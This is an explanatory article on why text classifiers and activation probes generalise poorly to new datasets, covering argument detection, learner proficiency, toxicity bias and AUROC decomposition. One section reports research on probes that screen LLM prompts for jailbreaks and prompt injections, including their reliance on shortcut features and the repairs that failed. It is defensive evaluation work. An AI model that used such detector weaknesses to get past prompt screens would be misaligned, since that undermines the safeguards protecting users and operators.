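The table shows the best score among the four models on seven of the datasets. The last column gives the scores for training and testing on the same dataset after removing the function words, a test described below.

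| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other 16 | Same dataset, function words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Reddit's Change My View forum | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Eight controversial topics | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Computer graphics papers | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
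| Debate posts labelled by five markers | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On the earnings calls, joint training did almost as well as training on the calls themselves. The largest gap was for the debate posts labelled by five markers. Classifiers trained on those posts did badly elsewhere, and classifiers trained elsewhere did badly on them, presumably because no other dataset defines an argument that way.

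### Removing the function words

To test whether the models had learned how arguments work, Feger and colleagues removed stop words, function words, discourse markers and punctuation from each sentence. This cut about half of its words, including any "because" or "therefore". One argument from a student essay became "increase routes people transport easily".

In the transfer tests, RoBERTa's average did not change, BERT's and DistilBERT's fell by at most 0.02, and WRAP's fell by 0.05. The researchers concluded that the first three models' performance did not depend on learning how arguments are constructed, and that WRAP's pretraining had made it more sensitive to argument structure.

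The transfer scores are weak evidence for this. RoBERTa averaged 0.57 before the change, and guessing gives about 0.5, so its score had little room to fall. The drop could have been this small even if the models had relied heavily on function words in their source datasets, because what they had learned already helped little on other datasets. WRAP started highest and fell furthest, and all four models ended between 0.55 and 0.57, which is also the pattern a floor near 0.55 would produce. After joint training, when scores started at 0.63 or more, three of the models lost 0.03 or 0.04.

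The results within each dataset are stronger evidence, because those scores started higher and could have fallen much further. Averaged over the 17 datasets, the best score fell by only 0.07, or by 0.05 without the five-marker dataset. On the medical abstracts, it fell from 0.89 to 0.87. Content words are therefore enough to achieve most of the measured performance on these datasets.

Not all of these words are topic words, however. "Prove" and "harmful" are content words that may indicate whether a sentence argues. The test shows which words are enough for a good score, but a classifier that sees the whole sentence may use others.

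### Malicious prompts

Transfer is important for classifiers that screen the prompts sent to a language model. These classifiers look for direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in something the model will read, such as an email). Their developers have reported AUROCs above 0.99, but usually on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts.

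In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that used the same setup. The classifiers were activation probes. For the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin fitted a logistic regression to the last layer's activations at the final token of the user's message.

Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Each part contained prompts from the same datasets, so the probe had always seen other examples from the dataset it was tested on, and its AUROC was 0.996. When whole datasets were left out of training, its AUROC was 0.912. The proportion of malicious-benign prompt pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from about one in 250 to about one in 11. Across four language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, AUROC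 was 0.080 to 0.165 lower when whole datasets were left out.

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to know the label. The probe wrongly flagged 1% of the benign Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17% when it included none. Several of the remaining datasets contain attacks hidden in emails, so the probe may have learned to associate the email format with attacks.

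Leaving a dataset out of training also lowered accuracy on five datasets that contain a fair mixture of both classes, so single-class datasets do not explain the whole drop. The average loss on these five was 12.5 points, and on one of them accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so some of this loss may come from a threshold that no longer suits the scores.

Fomin computed the AUROC of 0.912 by combining the scores from 17 separately trained probes into one ranking, because a dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own. If one probe gives higher scores overall than another, the combined AUROC can fall even when each probe ranks prompts well.

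Results varied too much between datasets for the average to predict how a probe would do on the next one. The probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, though both contain direct requests for harmful content. On a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 99%, and a probe on the smallest model caught none.

Leaving out one dataset can also be too easy a test if a similar dataset remains in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, the probe caught an average of 45% of their prompts, down from 71%.

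Both this study and the one on arguments may slightly understate the gap, because some choices in each were made using labels from the test dataset, which a builder might not have for a new dataset. Fomin chose the layer for some of the language models by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, and Feger and colleagues tuned their training settings on labelled sentences from the test dataset.

### Features that identify the dataset

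Fomin trained another logistic regression to predict which dataset a prompt came from. It was 89.1% accurate on the activations. It reached 96.6% on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token. Researchers use these features because they are often easier to interpret than the activations.

This shows that the activations contain the information needed to identify a dataset. To find out whether the probe for malicious prompts relied on it, Fomin compared the weight of each autoencoder feature before and after leaving out a dataset. Let *w_j* be the weight of feature *j* after training on every dataset, and *w_j*^(−i) its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The feature's *retention* is

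r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

A retention near 1 means the weight doesn't fall much, whichever dataset is missing. A retention near 0 means it almost disappears without one of the datasets, and a negative retention means it changes sign. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma-3-27B. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off. On the Llama model, 7 of the 50 features would be shortcuts with a cut-off of 0.3, and 28 would be with a cut-off of 0.7.

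Six of the 14 shortcuts on the Llama model were active at clearly different rates on malicious and benign prompts, so checking how well each feature separates the classes would have missed them. One had 3% retention when a particular mixed dataset was missing.

A feature can have low retention and still be related to the target property. If two features carry the same information, leaving out a dataset can move weight from one to the other while the probe's scores barely change. A feature may also detect a real kind of attack that only one dataset contains. Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

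### Repairs that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven repairs, six on the Llama model and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in the overall leave-one-dataset-out result.

| Repair | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
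| Weighting prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the method |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy by 21 points on a dataset of email attacks and lowered it by 34 points on the attacks in tool output. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The dataset directions also accounted for 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Fomin concludes that the activations represent dataset identity and maliciousness in partly overlapping directions, so removing one damages the other.

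The bound of Ben-David and colleagues suggests that hiding the dataset can fail because it may increase λ even as it reduces d(S, T). *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with single numbers in place of sentences. The source numbers lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½. The new numbers lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. One rule, "positive between −½ and 1½", is right for both datasets. Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every new one makes the two sets look identical, with both between 0 and 1. But the positives are now in the upper half of the source set and the lower half of the new one, so any classifier's error rates on the two datasets add up to 100%.

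Zhao and colleagues also prove that if prevalence differs between two datasets, making their features look the same puts a lower limit on the combined error. In Fomin's collection, prevalence ranges from 0% to 100%. If the features of an all-malicious dataset looked exactly like those of an all-benign one, no classifier could tell the two datasets apart.

There is some evidence of this effect in trained networks. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that the lowest achievable joint error was much higher on features from adversarial training than on features from an ordinary pretrained image network. A better repair may still exist, and Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings.

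### Language proficiency in nine collections

Probes that predict a level instead of a yes or no also transfer poorly. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tried to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. They used 6,049 texts from nine collections in seven languages. Each text had a level on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2, and they merged the top two levels. They trained five kinds of probe on the activations of seven language models.

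The researchers measured performance by quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each error by the square of the number of levels it is off by. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score of about 0 means agreement no better than chance. The probes averaged 0.587 on held-out texts from the collections they were trained on, and 0.379 when tested on a collection left out of training entirely.

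For comparison, a baseline model used only text length, average sentence length and average word length. Its score fell from 0.446 to 0.336, and the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what the probes had gained from the activations did not carry over to a new collection.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of the collections, such as their language, topics and rating methods. The collections differ in all of these, and also in the levels of their texts. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 are at A2 or B1, while 487 of the 488 English essays in another collection are at B1 or above. A probe tested on a mixture of collections can therefore improve its score just by recognising which collection a text came from, but this doesn't help when all the test texts come from one collection.

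Leaving out a collection often means leaving out a language too, because five of the seven languages appear in only one collection. The levels may also differ in meaning between collections. In one Portuguese collection, a text's label comes from the course its author was taking. In one English collection, the levels come from a ranking based on 37 people's comparisons of pairs of essays. A probe's output could therefore differ from some of these labels even if it measured proficiency perfectly.

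### Different labels or a worse classifier

The meaning of the labels varies even more among the argument datasets than among the learner texts. In one dataset that Feger and colleagues used, the positive sentences make a comparison, such as preferring one database program to another. In another, the labels depend on where the text appears on a debate website. Text from the introduction is negative, and text from the sections for and against is positive. A classifier trained on the first dataset could correctly find every comparison on the debate website and still score badly.

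The errors in the transfer tests are consistent with such differences. On average, the classifiers missed 44% of the arguments and wrongly flagged 26% of the other sentences. Feger and colleagues attribute this imbalance to differences in definition, but a threshold too high for the new dataset would also make a classifier miss arguments.

To interpret a transfer score, it helps to train a *ceiling classifier* on part of the new dataset and test it on the rest. Its score roughly indicates how well any classifier of that type can predict the new labels. On the Change My View posts, a classifier trained on the other datasets scores 0.63, well below the average of 0.79, but the ceiling is only 0.67. Little of the shortfall therefore comes from the change of dataset. Either the labels are inconsistent or the models cannot learn them from 1,020 sentences. On the computer graphics papers, the ceiling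 is 0.84 and the transfer score is 0.59, so the labels are predictable, but the classifier trained on other datasets misses some of what predicts them.

The ceiling does not explain why an outside classifier scores below it. The annotators of the graphics papers may have used a different definition, or the outside classifier may have relied on the wrong features. The ceiling can also be too high as a target, because the ceiling classifier may use surface features of the new dataset. In the five-marker dataset, a ceiling of 0.96 mostly reflects how easily a model can find five words. If the new dataset is small, the ceiling can be too low, as in the Persian hate-speech data.

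Relabelling gives more direct evidence. Annotators relabel a random sample of the new dataset using the source dataset's guideline, without seeing the original labels or the classifier's decisions. With only two possible labels, the new label must match either the classifier or the original label wherever those two disagree. If it matches the classifier, the disagreement comes from how the new dataset was labelled, and if it matches the original label, the classifier has made an error under the source guideline.

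Suppose the sample has 200 sentences, and the classifier agrees with the original labels on 130 of them:

| | New label matches the classifier | New label does not match the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier agreed with the original label (130) | 120 | 10 |
| Classifier disagreed with the original label (70) | 50 | 20 |

The classifier is 65% accurate by the original labels and 85% accurate by the source definition. The two sets of labels differ on 60 sentences, the 50 and the 10, so a classifier that applied the source definition perfectly would be only 70% accurate by the original labels. If the same classifier was 86% accurate on its source dataset, it has transferred well, and most of the apparent loss came from the difference in labels.

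The sample has to include sentences where the classifier and the original labels agree. If the annotators relabelled only the 70 apparent errors, every change would count in the classifier's favour, and the builders would never find the 10 sentences where both were wrong.

The annotators should also relabel some sentences from the source dataset, mixed in with the others. If their labels often differ from the original ones there too, either they are applying the guideline differently from the first annotators, or the guideline is too vague to settle the question. With 200 sentences, the margin of error on an accuracy of 85% is about 5 points either way, which is small enough to detect a difference as large as the one in this example.

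## What the order of the scores shows

The 100 held-out sentences from the debate site include 40 arguments and 60 other sentences, so the AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC, depends on 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of an argument and a non-argument. Call a sentence *on topic* if it concerns nuclear power and *off topic* if it doesn't. Since 30 of the arguments and 6 of the other sentences are on topic, the pairs divide into four kinds:

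| Argument | Non-argument | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| on topic | off topic | 30 × 54 = 1,620 |
| on topic | on topic | 30 × 6 = 180 |
| off topic | off topic | 10 × 54 = 540 |
| off topic | on topic | 10 × 6 = 60 |

A classifier that detected only the topic would order the 1,620 pairs correctly and the 60 wrongly (only 2.5% of the total), and would tie on the remaining 720. Ties count half, so its AUROC would be (1,620 + 360) / 2,400 = 0.825, even though it could not recognise an argument.

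### The overall value as a weighted average

Each kind of pair has an AUROC of its own, and the overall AUROC is their average, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind. Let *a* be the share of positives that are on topic and *b* the share of negatives that are on topic. Then

AUROC = a(1 − b)·A(on, off) + ab·A(on, on) + (1 − a)(1 − b)·A(off, off) + (1 − a)b·A(off, on)

where A(on, off) is the probability that an on-topic positive scores above an off-topic negative, and likewise for the others. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, gave this formula for any number of groups. With ten topics there are 100 kinds of pair, and only ten of them compare sentences on the same topic.

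The overall AUROC can be high even if the classifier fails within one group. In a six-item example from *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025), the overall AUROC is 0.889, but the AUROC within one of the two groups is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The overall AUROC can also be low even if the ranking within every group is perfect. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that orders every pair within a group correctly but orders pairs from different groups by group alone. With ten groups of equal size, each half positive, the score's overall AUROC is 0.55.

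Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on real data about criminal defendants to give higher scores to people who did not reoffend within two years than to people who reoffended violently. The AUROC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants, which suggests that the score worked slightly better for Black defendants. Comparisons between the groups showed a much larger difference. A Black defendant who had not reoffended scored above a white defendant who had reoffended violently in only 60% of pairs. With the races reversed, the figure was 81%.

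### The same classifier on two datasets

An invented score model shows how much the mix of pairs can matter. Suppose the score of a sentence is

score = 0.5 (if it is an argument) + 2 (if it is on topic) + noise

where the noise comes from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This classifier has learned something about arguments but far more about the topic.

The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2. The probability that the positive sentence scores higher is therefore Φ(d/√2), where *d* is the average amount by which the positive sentence's score exceeds the negative's and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the source dataset, 95% of positives and 5% of negatives are on topic. In the new dataset, half of each class is on topic, so topic and label are independent.

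| Kind of pair | Average difference | AUROC | Share of source pairs | Share of new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic positive, off-topic negative | 2.5 | 0.96 | 90.25% | 25% |
| Both on topic or both off topic | 0.5 | 0.64 | 9.5% | 50% |
| Off-topic positive, on-topic negative | −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.25% | 25% |

The overall AUROC is 0.93 on the source dataset and 0.60 on the new one, even though the classifier and its AUROC on each kind of pair are the same. If the correlation reversed, so that 5% of positives and 95% of negatives were on topic, the overall AUROC would fall to 0.19.

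Neither a misplaced threshold nor a change in prevalence can explain the fall to 0.60. Making positives rarer, without changing what they are like, reduces the number of pairs of every kind by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same.

Without the 0.5 for arguments, the score would have an AUROC of 0.88 on the source dataset, so most of the 0.93 comes from topic. Without the 2 for topic, it would have an AUROC of 0.64 on both datasets. Builders who compared the full score with the topic-free one by held-out AUROC on the source dataset would pick the full score, 0.93 against 0.64, even though it is slightly worse on the new dataset.

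Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for reversals of this kind in real data. They compared 35 methods of scoring how uncertain a language model is about an answer, using 11,019 answers to questions from four benchmarks. A good method ranks wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. On half of the data, they found 238 pairs of methods in which one method did better both overall and on each benchmark separately. In 62 of these pairs, the other method did better on some mix of the four benchmarks.

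When the researchers tried the same mixes on the other half of the data, 55 of the 62 reversals recurred. Only 13 recurred under all three ways of marking answers right or wrong, so many of the reversals depended on the labels. The reversals came from methods that gave some benchmarks higher scores overall than others. After the researchers adjusted each method's scores to have a similar distribution on every benchmark, no method that won on all four benchmarks lost on any mix of them.

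Movahhedrad and colleagues also tested four confidence scores for an image classifier. Every score that was ahead on all four families of image distortion in one part of the data stayed ahead on every mix of those families in another part. So changing the mix can reverse which score is ahead, but often doesn't.

Builders can check how much of a fall in AUROC comes from the mix. They estimate the AUROC for each kind of pair on the source dataset, estimate *a* and *b* from a labelled sample of the new dataset, and put these numbers into the formula. In the invented example, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.60. If the measured AUROC on the new dataset were 0.52, something besides the mix would have changed too, perhaps the kind of arguments people make or the labelling guideline.

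In this check, the estimate for pairs of an off-topic positive and an on-topic negative is the least certain, because the held-out set from the debate site has only ten such positives and six such negatives. These are also the pairs on which the classifier does worst.

### Toxicity classifiers and identity terms

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) uses this split to examine the Perspective API, a public service that scores online comments for toxicity. It defines a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. The first version of the classifier gave high scores to harmless comments that contained words such as "gay".

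They call comments that mention a particular identity the *subgroup* and all other comments the *background*, and they report three AUROCs for each identity. The last column of the table gives these AUROCs for the invented score model, with on-topic sentences as the subgroup.

| Measure | Positives from | Negatives from | Meaning of a low value | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | The classifier separates the classes poorly within the subgroup. | 0.64 |
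| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | background | subgroup | Negatives in the subgroup score too high, so false positives are likely there. | 0.14 |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | subgroup | background | Positives in the subgroup score too low, so false negatives are likely there. | 0.96 |

Borkan and colleagues first used 77,000 sentences that they generated by putting 50 identity terms into templates. Half of the sentences were toxic. These are some of the results for the first version of the classifier and for the sixth, which its developers had tried to make less sensitive to such terms:

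| Term | Subgroup AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BNSP AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Among sentences containing "homosexual", version 1 almost always scored toxic sentences above harmless ones. But a harmless sentence with the word usually scored above a toxic sentence without it. The classifier had learned to recognise toxicity, but also to raise the score for the word itself. For "straight", the error was smaller and went the other way, with some toxic sentences containing the word scoring below harmless sentences without it.

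The improvement in version 6 looks smaller when sentences with the same label are compared. If a term had no effect on the score, a harmless sentence with the term would score above a harmless sentence without it about half the time. For "homosexual", the sentence with the term scored higher in practically all pairs in version 1 and in about 95% of pairs in version 6. The term still raised scores in version 6, but rarely by enough to put a harmless sentence above a toxic one.

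Borkan and colleagues then used a set of real comments. People had labelled 1.8 million of them for toxicity, and 450,000 of those also for the identities they mention. The AUROCs were lower than on the templates and varied more between identities. In short comments about homosexuality, version 1's scores for toxic and non-toxic comments overlapped almost entirely, so the classifier also had trouble telling them apart within the subgroup. This problem did not show up with the templates, probably because their sentences were deliberately simple and either clearly toxic or clearly harmless.

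Two classifiers can have nearly the same overall AUROC and opposite weaknesses. In *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, Bikkanur and Zorian (2019) trained one BERT model on comments that mostly mentioned no identity and another on a mixture. Their overall AUROCs were 0.973 and 0.970. On comments about homosexuality, the first model had a BPSN AUC of 0.944 and a BNSP AUC of 0.927, while the second had 0.870 and 0.973. The first model was thus more likely to miss toxic comments about homosexuality, and the second was more likely to flag harmless ones. These differences barely affect the overall AUROC because only 2,223 of the roughly 300,000 test comments were in this subgroup.

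Averaging the measures over many identities makes them much less useful. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, fine-tuned BERT to detect misogyny in Italian. The model had an F1 of 0.84 on the ordinary test set, but on template sentences it did no better than guessing, with AUCs averaged over all the identity terms of 0.47 (subgroup), 0.48 (BPSN) and 0.48 (BNSP).

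The last two averages, of the BNSP AUC and the BPSN AUC, are equal by construction. If every term appears in the same templates, a toxic sentence with term A and a harmless sentence with term B form a pair that counts towards both the BNSP AUC of A and the BPSN AUC of B, so the two averages cover the same pairs. Readers can tell from the values for individual terms, but not from these averages, whether the errors are mainly false positives or false negatives.

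### Why pinned AUC misled

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues), an earlier paper from the same research group, proposed a single number for each identity, called *pinned AUC*. It is the AUROC on the subgroup combined with an equally large random sample of the whole test set. The equal sizes prevent a large background from outweighing a small subgroup. But pinned AUC is still a weighted average over different kinds of pairs, and the weights depend on how many of the subgroup's sentences are positive.

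Pinned AUC can change with the share of on-topic sentences that are positive, even when the classifier stays the same. In the invented score model, suppose the random sample is half positive and contains almost no on-topic sentences. The pinned AUC is then 0.39 if 10% of the on-topic sentences are positive, 0.60 if half are, and 0.78 if 90% are. The subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs stay at 0.64, 0.14 and 0.96 in all three cases.

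Comparing pinned AUCs is fair on template sentences if the same share of each term's sentences is toxic. In real comments, that share varies widely between identities. In the data that Borkan and colleagues collected, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 15% of those that mentioned men and 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. The group acknowledged the problem in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), which warns that the measure can obscure bias unless researchers carefully control the class distributions.

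Even with equal prevalence, a low pinned AUC can mean that the classifier separates the classes poorly within the subgroup, or that it scores the whole subgroup too high or too low. The three separate AUROCs distinguish these cases.

### Reading a ranked list

Builders can calculate an AUROC for each kind of pair only if they already suspect a particular surface feature. If they don't, they can sort the sentences by score and read some of them. This is risky because people find patterns very easily.

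Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ranked sentences by how strongly they activated single neurons in BERT. For one neuron, the highest-ranked Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events, and the highest-ranked sentences from novels described characters taking out objects. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would form a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron detects.

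The researchers then asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets whose sentences ranked highest for a neuron, 82% of those whose sentences ranked highest for a random direction in the activations, and 14% of those whose sentences were chosen at random. A clear theme at the top of a list is therefore weak evidence about what a score measures, even if the theme is real.

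Unusual sentences partly explain the effect. On the Quora data, the 1% of sentences most distant from the others filled 48% of all places in the neurons' top tens. Bolukbasi and colleagues still saw the effect after removing these sentences.

It is safer to choose the ranks before reading any sentences, for instance ten sentences each from the top, the 90th, 75th, 50th, 25th and 10th percentiles, and the bottom. Someone who does not know the scores or labels should read these groups in random order, mixed with groups of randomly chosen sentences, and note what each group has in common. A pattern is more convincing if it becomes steadily more common as scores rise, and if it appears in more than one dataset.

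Word counts can test such a trend with less effort. Builders divide the ranked list into fifths and count how often a word occurs in each. If the five counts were in random order, they would rise or fall steadily only 1.7% of the time (2 of 120 possible orders). Bolukbasi and colleagues found a steady trend for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. Many of the trends in one dataset were therefore real there but did not hold elsewhere. With thousands of words to try, some will also show a steady trend by chance.

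The most informative sentences to read are usually the highest-scoring negatives and the lowest-scoring positives. The share of positives that score below a negative, averaged over all negatives, is 1 − AUROC (again with ties counted as half). The highest-scoring negatives have the largest shares, so they account for a disproportionate part of the ranking error. Some of these negatives will be positives that an annotator mislabelled. The builders should count those separately, because they aren't evidence of how the classifier uses topic.

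A trait shared by high-scoring negatives means little unless we know how common it is among all negatives. In the invented model, 99% of the highest-scoring tenth of negatives in the new dataset are on topic, compared with 50% of all negatives there. In the source dataset, only about 35% of the highest-scoring tenth are on topic, but that is seven times the 5% share among all negatives there.

### Comparison with a topic-only classifier

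If the reading suggests that topic matters, builders can measure how closely the scores follow topic. They train a second classifier on topic words alone and compare its scores with the original classifier's, separately for the positives and the negatives.

Separating the examples by label is essential because topic and label have a correlation of 0.9 in the invented source dataset. A perfect argument detector, which scores every argument 1 and everything else 0, would therefore also have a correlation of 0.9 with topic, even though its score would not vary with topic within either label. The invented classifier's score has a correlation with topic of about 0.4 within each label in the source dataset, and 0.71 in the new one. The source value is lower only because nearly all positives there are on topic and nearly all negatives are off topic, so topic varies little within each label.

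The builders can check whether such a correlation could be due to chance by shuffling the topic scores many times among sentences with the same label and recomputing the correlation each time. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) introduces a more general test of the same hypothesis, that the predictions are independent of a confounder (here, topic) once the true value is known. The test also works when the target is a number instead of a yes or no. Spisak applied it to models that used brain scans from 1,865 people and found that some advanced corrections for confounders may leave some bias.

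Spisak's test can detect that a confounder influences a model, but not that it explains everything the model does. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* therefore combines it with a second test, whose null hypothesis is that the confounder drives the model entirely. With enough sentences, both tests would reject their null hypotheses for the invented classifier, because it uses topic and also detects arguments.

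With enough sentences, even a trivial influence is statistically significant, so the size of the correlation matters more than the p-value. Some correlation within a label can also be legitimate. If people argue more explicitly about nuclear power than about school uniforms, a good argument detector may give the arguments about nuclear power higher scores.

### When a split by group misleads

An AUROC for a group is hard to interpret if the builders chose the group because of its errors. Suppose a classifier scores sentences completely at random, and the builders examine 1,000 words that each occur in ten negatives. The true BPSN AUC is 0.5 for every word, but the lowest of the 1,000 measured values will typically be around 0.2. The builders would conclude that the classifier overreacts to the word with that value, although the word has no effect on the scores. They can avoid this mistake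 by looking for suspicious words in one half of the data and measuring the AUROC in the other half.

Automatic searches for groups on which a classifier does unusually badly need the same precaution. *SubROC* (2025) presents a method for such searches. In its tests, group size and class balance affected AUROC less than the area under the precision-recall curve, which makes AUROC the better measure for this purpose. Using AUROC does not remove the error that comes from picking the worst of many groups.

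Small groups are also a problem when the builders choose them in advance. Twenty positives and twenty negatives make 400 pairs, but these contain far less information than 400 independent observations because each sentence occurs in 20 of them. If the true AUROC is 0.64, the margin of error is about 0.17, so the measured value could easily be below 0.5 or as high as 0.8. Kallus and Zhou point to a standard method for calculating confidence intervals that accounts for the overlap between pairs. The value of 0.5 in Sudjianto and Liu's example is based on only two pairs, one of them in the wrong order.

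Comments about some groups may also be harder to classify than comments about others. Bikkanur and Zorian tested a word-count classifier, an older kind of neural network and BERT on comments about nine identities. All three had a lower AUROC on comments about homosexuality (0.67, 0.78 and 0.85 respectively) than on comments about women (0.71, 0.87 and 0.96), though they process text very differently. Bikkanur and Zorian think this is because the training data contained fewer comments about homosexuality. These comments may also be harder to judge or less consistently labeled.

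Differences in difficulty can also affect comparisons between groups. If the on-topic negatives come from heated debates and the off-topic ones from encyclopedia articles, the on-topic negatives will look more like arguments whatever their subject. The BPSN AUC will then be low even for a classifier that ignores topic words. Changing only the topic of a sentence avoids this problem, but it requires new sentences.

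Finally, some changes in the scores leave their order intact. In a simulation by Borkan and colleagues, a classifier gave one subgroup slightly higher scores than the background, but the subgroup's negatives rarely scored above background positives. The subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs were 1.0, 0.99 and 1.0. Yet when a subgroup sentence was paired with a background sentence of the same label, the subgroup sentence scored higher in 92% of pairs, so a threshold that worked well for the background could still flag many harmless sentences in the subgroup.

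Subtracting 3 from every score in the invented model would not change its AUROC on the new dataset, but a classifier with a fixed threshold would then miss many more arguments.

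## What precision and recall show as the threshold moves

Unlike AUROC, a classifier's performance as a filter depends on the threshold and the prevalence. The changes in precision and recall as the threshold rises also help show what the classifier has learned.

### How precision depends on prevalence

Suppose a share *p* of N sentences are positive. Write TPR (true-positive rate) for recall and FPR for the false-positive rate. The classifier flags TPR · *p*N positives and FPR · (1 − *p*)N negatives. Precision is the number of flagged positives divided by the number of flagged sentences, so N cancels:

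precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The same relation is simpler in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

At a prevalence of 5%, there are 19 negative sentences for every positive one. For half of the flagged sentences to be positive, recall must be 19 times the false-positive rate. A classifier with 80% recall therefore needs a false-positive rate of about 4%.

### How to build the curve

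To draw a precision-recall curve, researchers sort the test sentences by score and lower the threshold past one sentence at a time, taking tied sentences together. After each step, they compute precision and recall, counting every sentence above the threshold as flagged. Passing a positive raises recall, while passing a negative lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, so the curve is jagged. Once the threshold has passed every sentence, the classifier flags them all, and precision equals the prevalence of positives in the test set.

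If the scores are unrelated to the labels, the classifier flags the same share of positives and negatives at any threshold, so TPR equals FPR and the formula gives a precision of *p* throughout. The chance level is therefore a horizontal line at the prevalence, whereas for AUROC it is always 0.5. A precision of 0.3 is worse than chance on a balanced dataset but six times the chance level at a prevalence of 5%.

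If many sentences have the same score, the curve has gaps, and filling them with straight lines makes the classifier look too good. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One threshold flags 5 positives and 5 negatives, and the next lower one flags 10 positives and 30 negatives, so precision falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Between these two points, the classifier flags five more negatives for each additional positive. At 6 positives it has flagged 10 negatives, so its precision is 0.375, but a straight line would give 0.45. In a more extreme case, with a single known point at a precision of 1 and a recall of 2%, the correct area under the curve is 0.031, and straight lines give 0.50.

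### The score model at 5% prevalence

In the invented score model from the previous section, a sentence gets 0.5 points for being an argument and 2 points for being on topic, plus random noise. Suppose 5% of sentences are arguments. The table compares the source dataset with a new one. In the source dataset, 95% of arguments and 5% of other sentences are on topic. In the new dataset, half of the arguments and half of the other sentences are on topic.

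| Threshold | Recall, source mix | Precision, source mix | Recall, new mix | Precision, new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.09 | 84% | 0.06 |
| 1.25 | 86% | 0.25 | 56% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 66% | 0.43 | 38% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.63 | 16% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.74 | 3% | 0.13 |

With the source mix, raising the threshold from 1.25 to 3 increases precision from 0.25 to 0.63. At 1.25, most false positives are off-topic sentences that scored high by chance, and the higher threshold removes nearly all of them. In the new dataset, the same change increases precision only from 0.06 to 0.09, because half the negatives are on topic and the classifier gives them high scores too.

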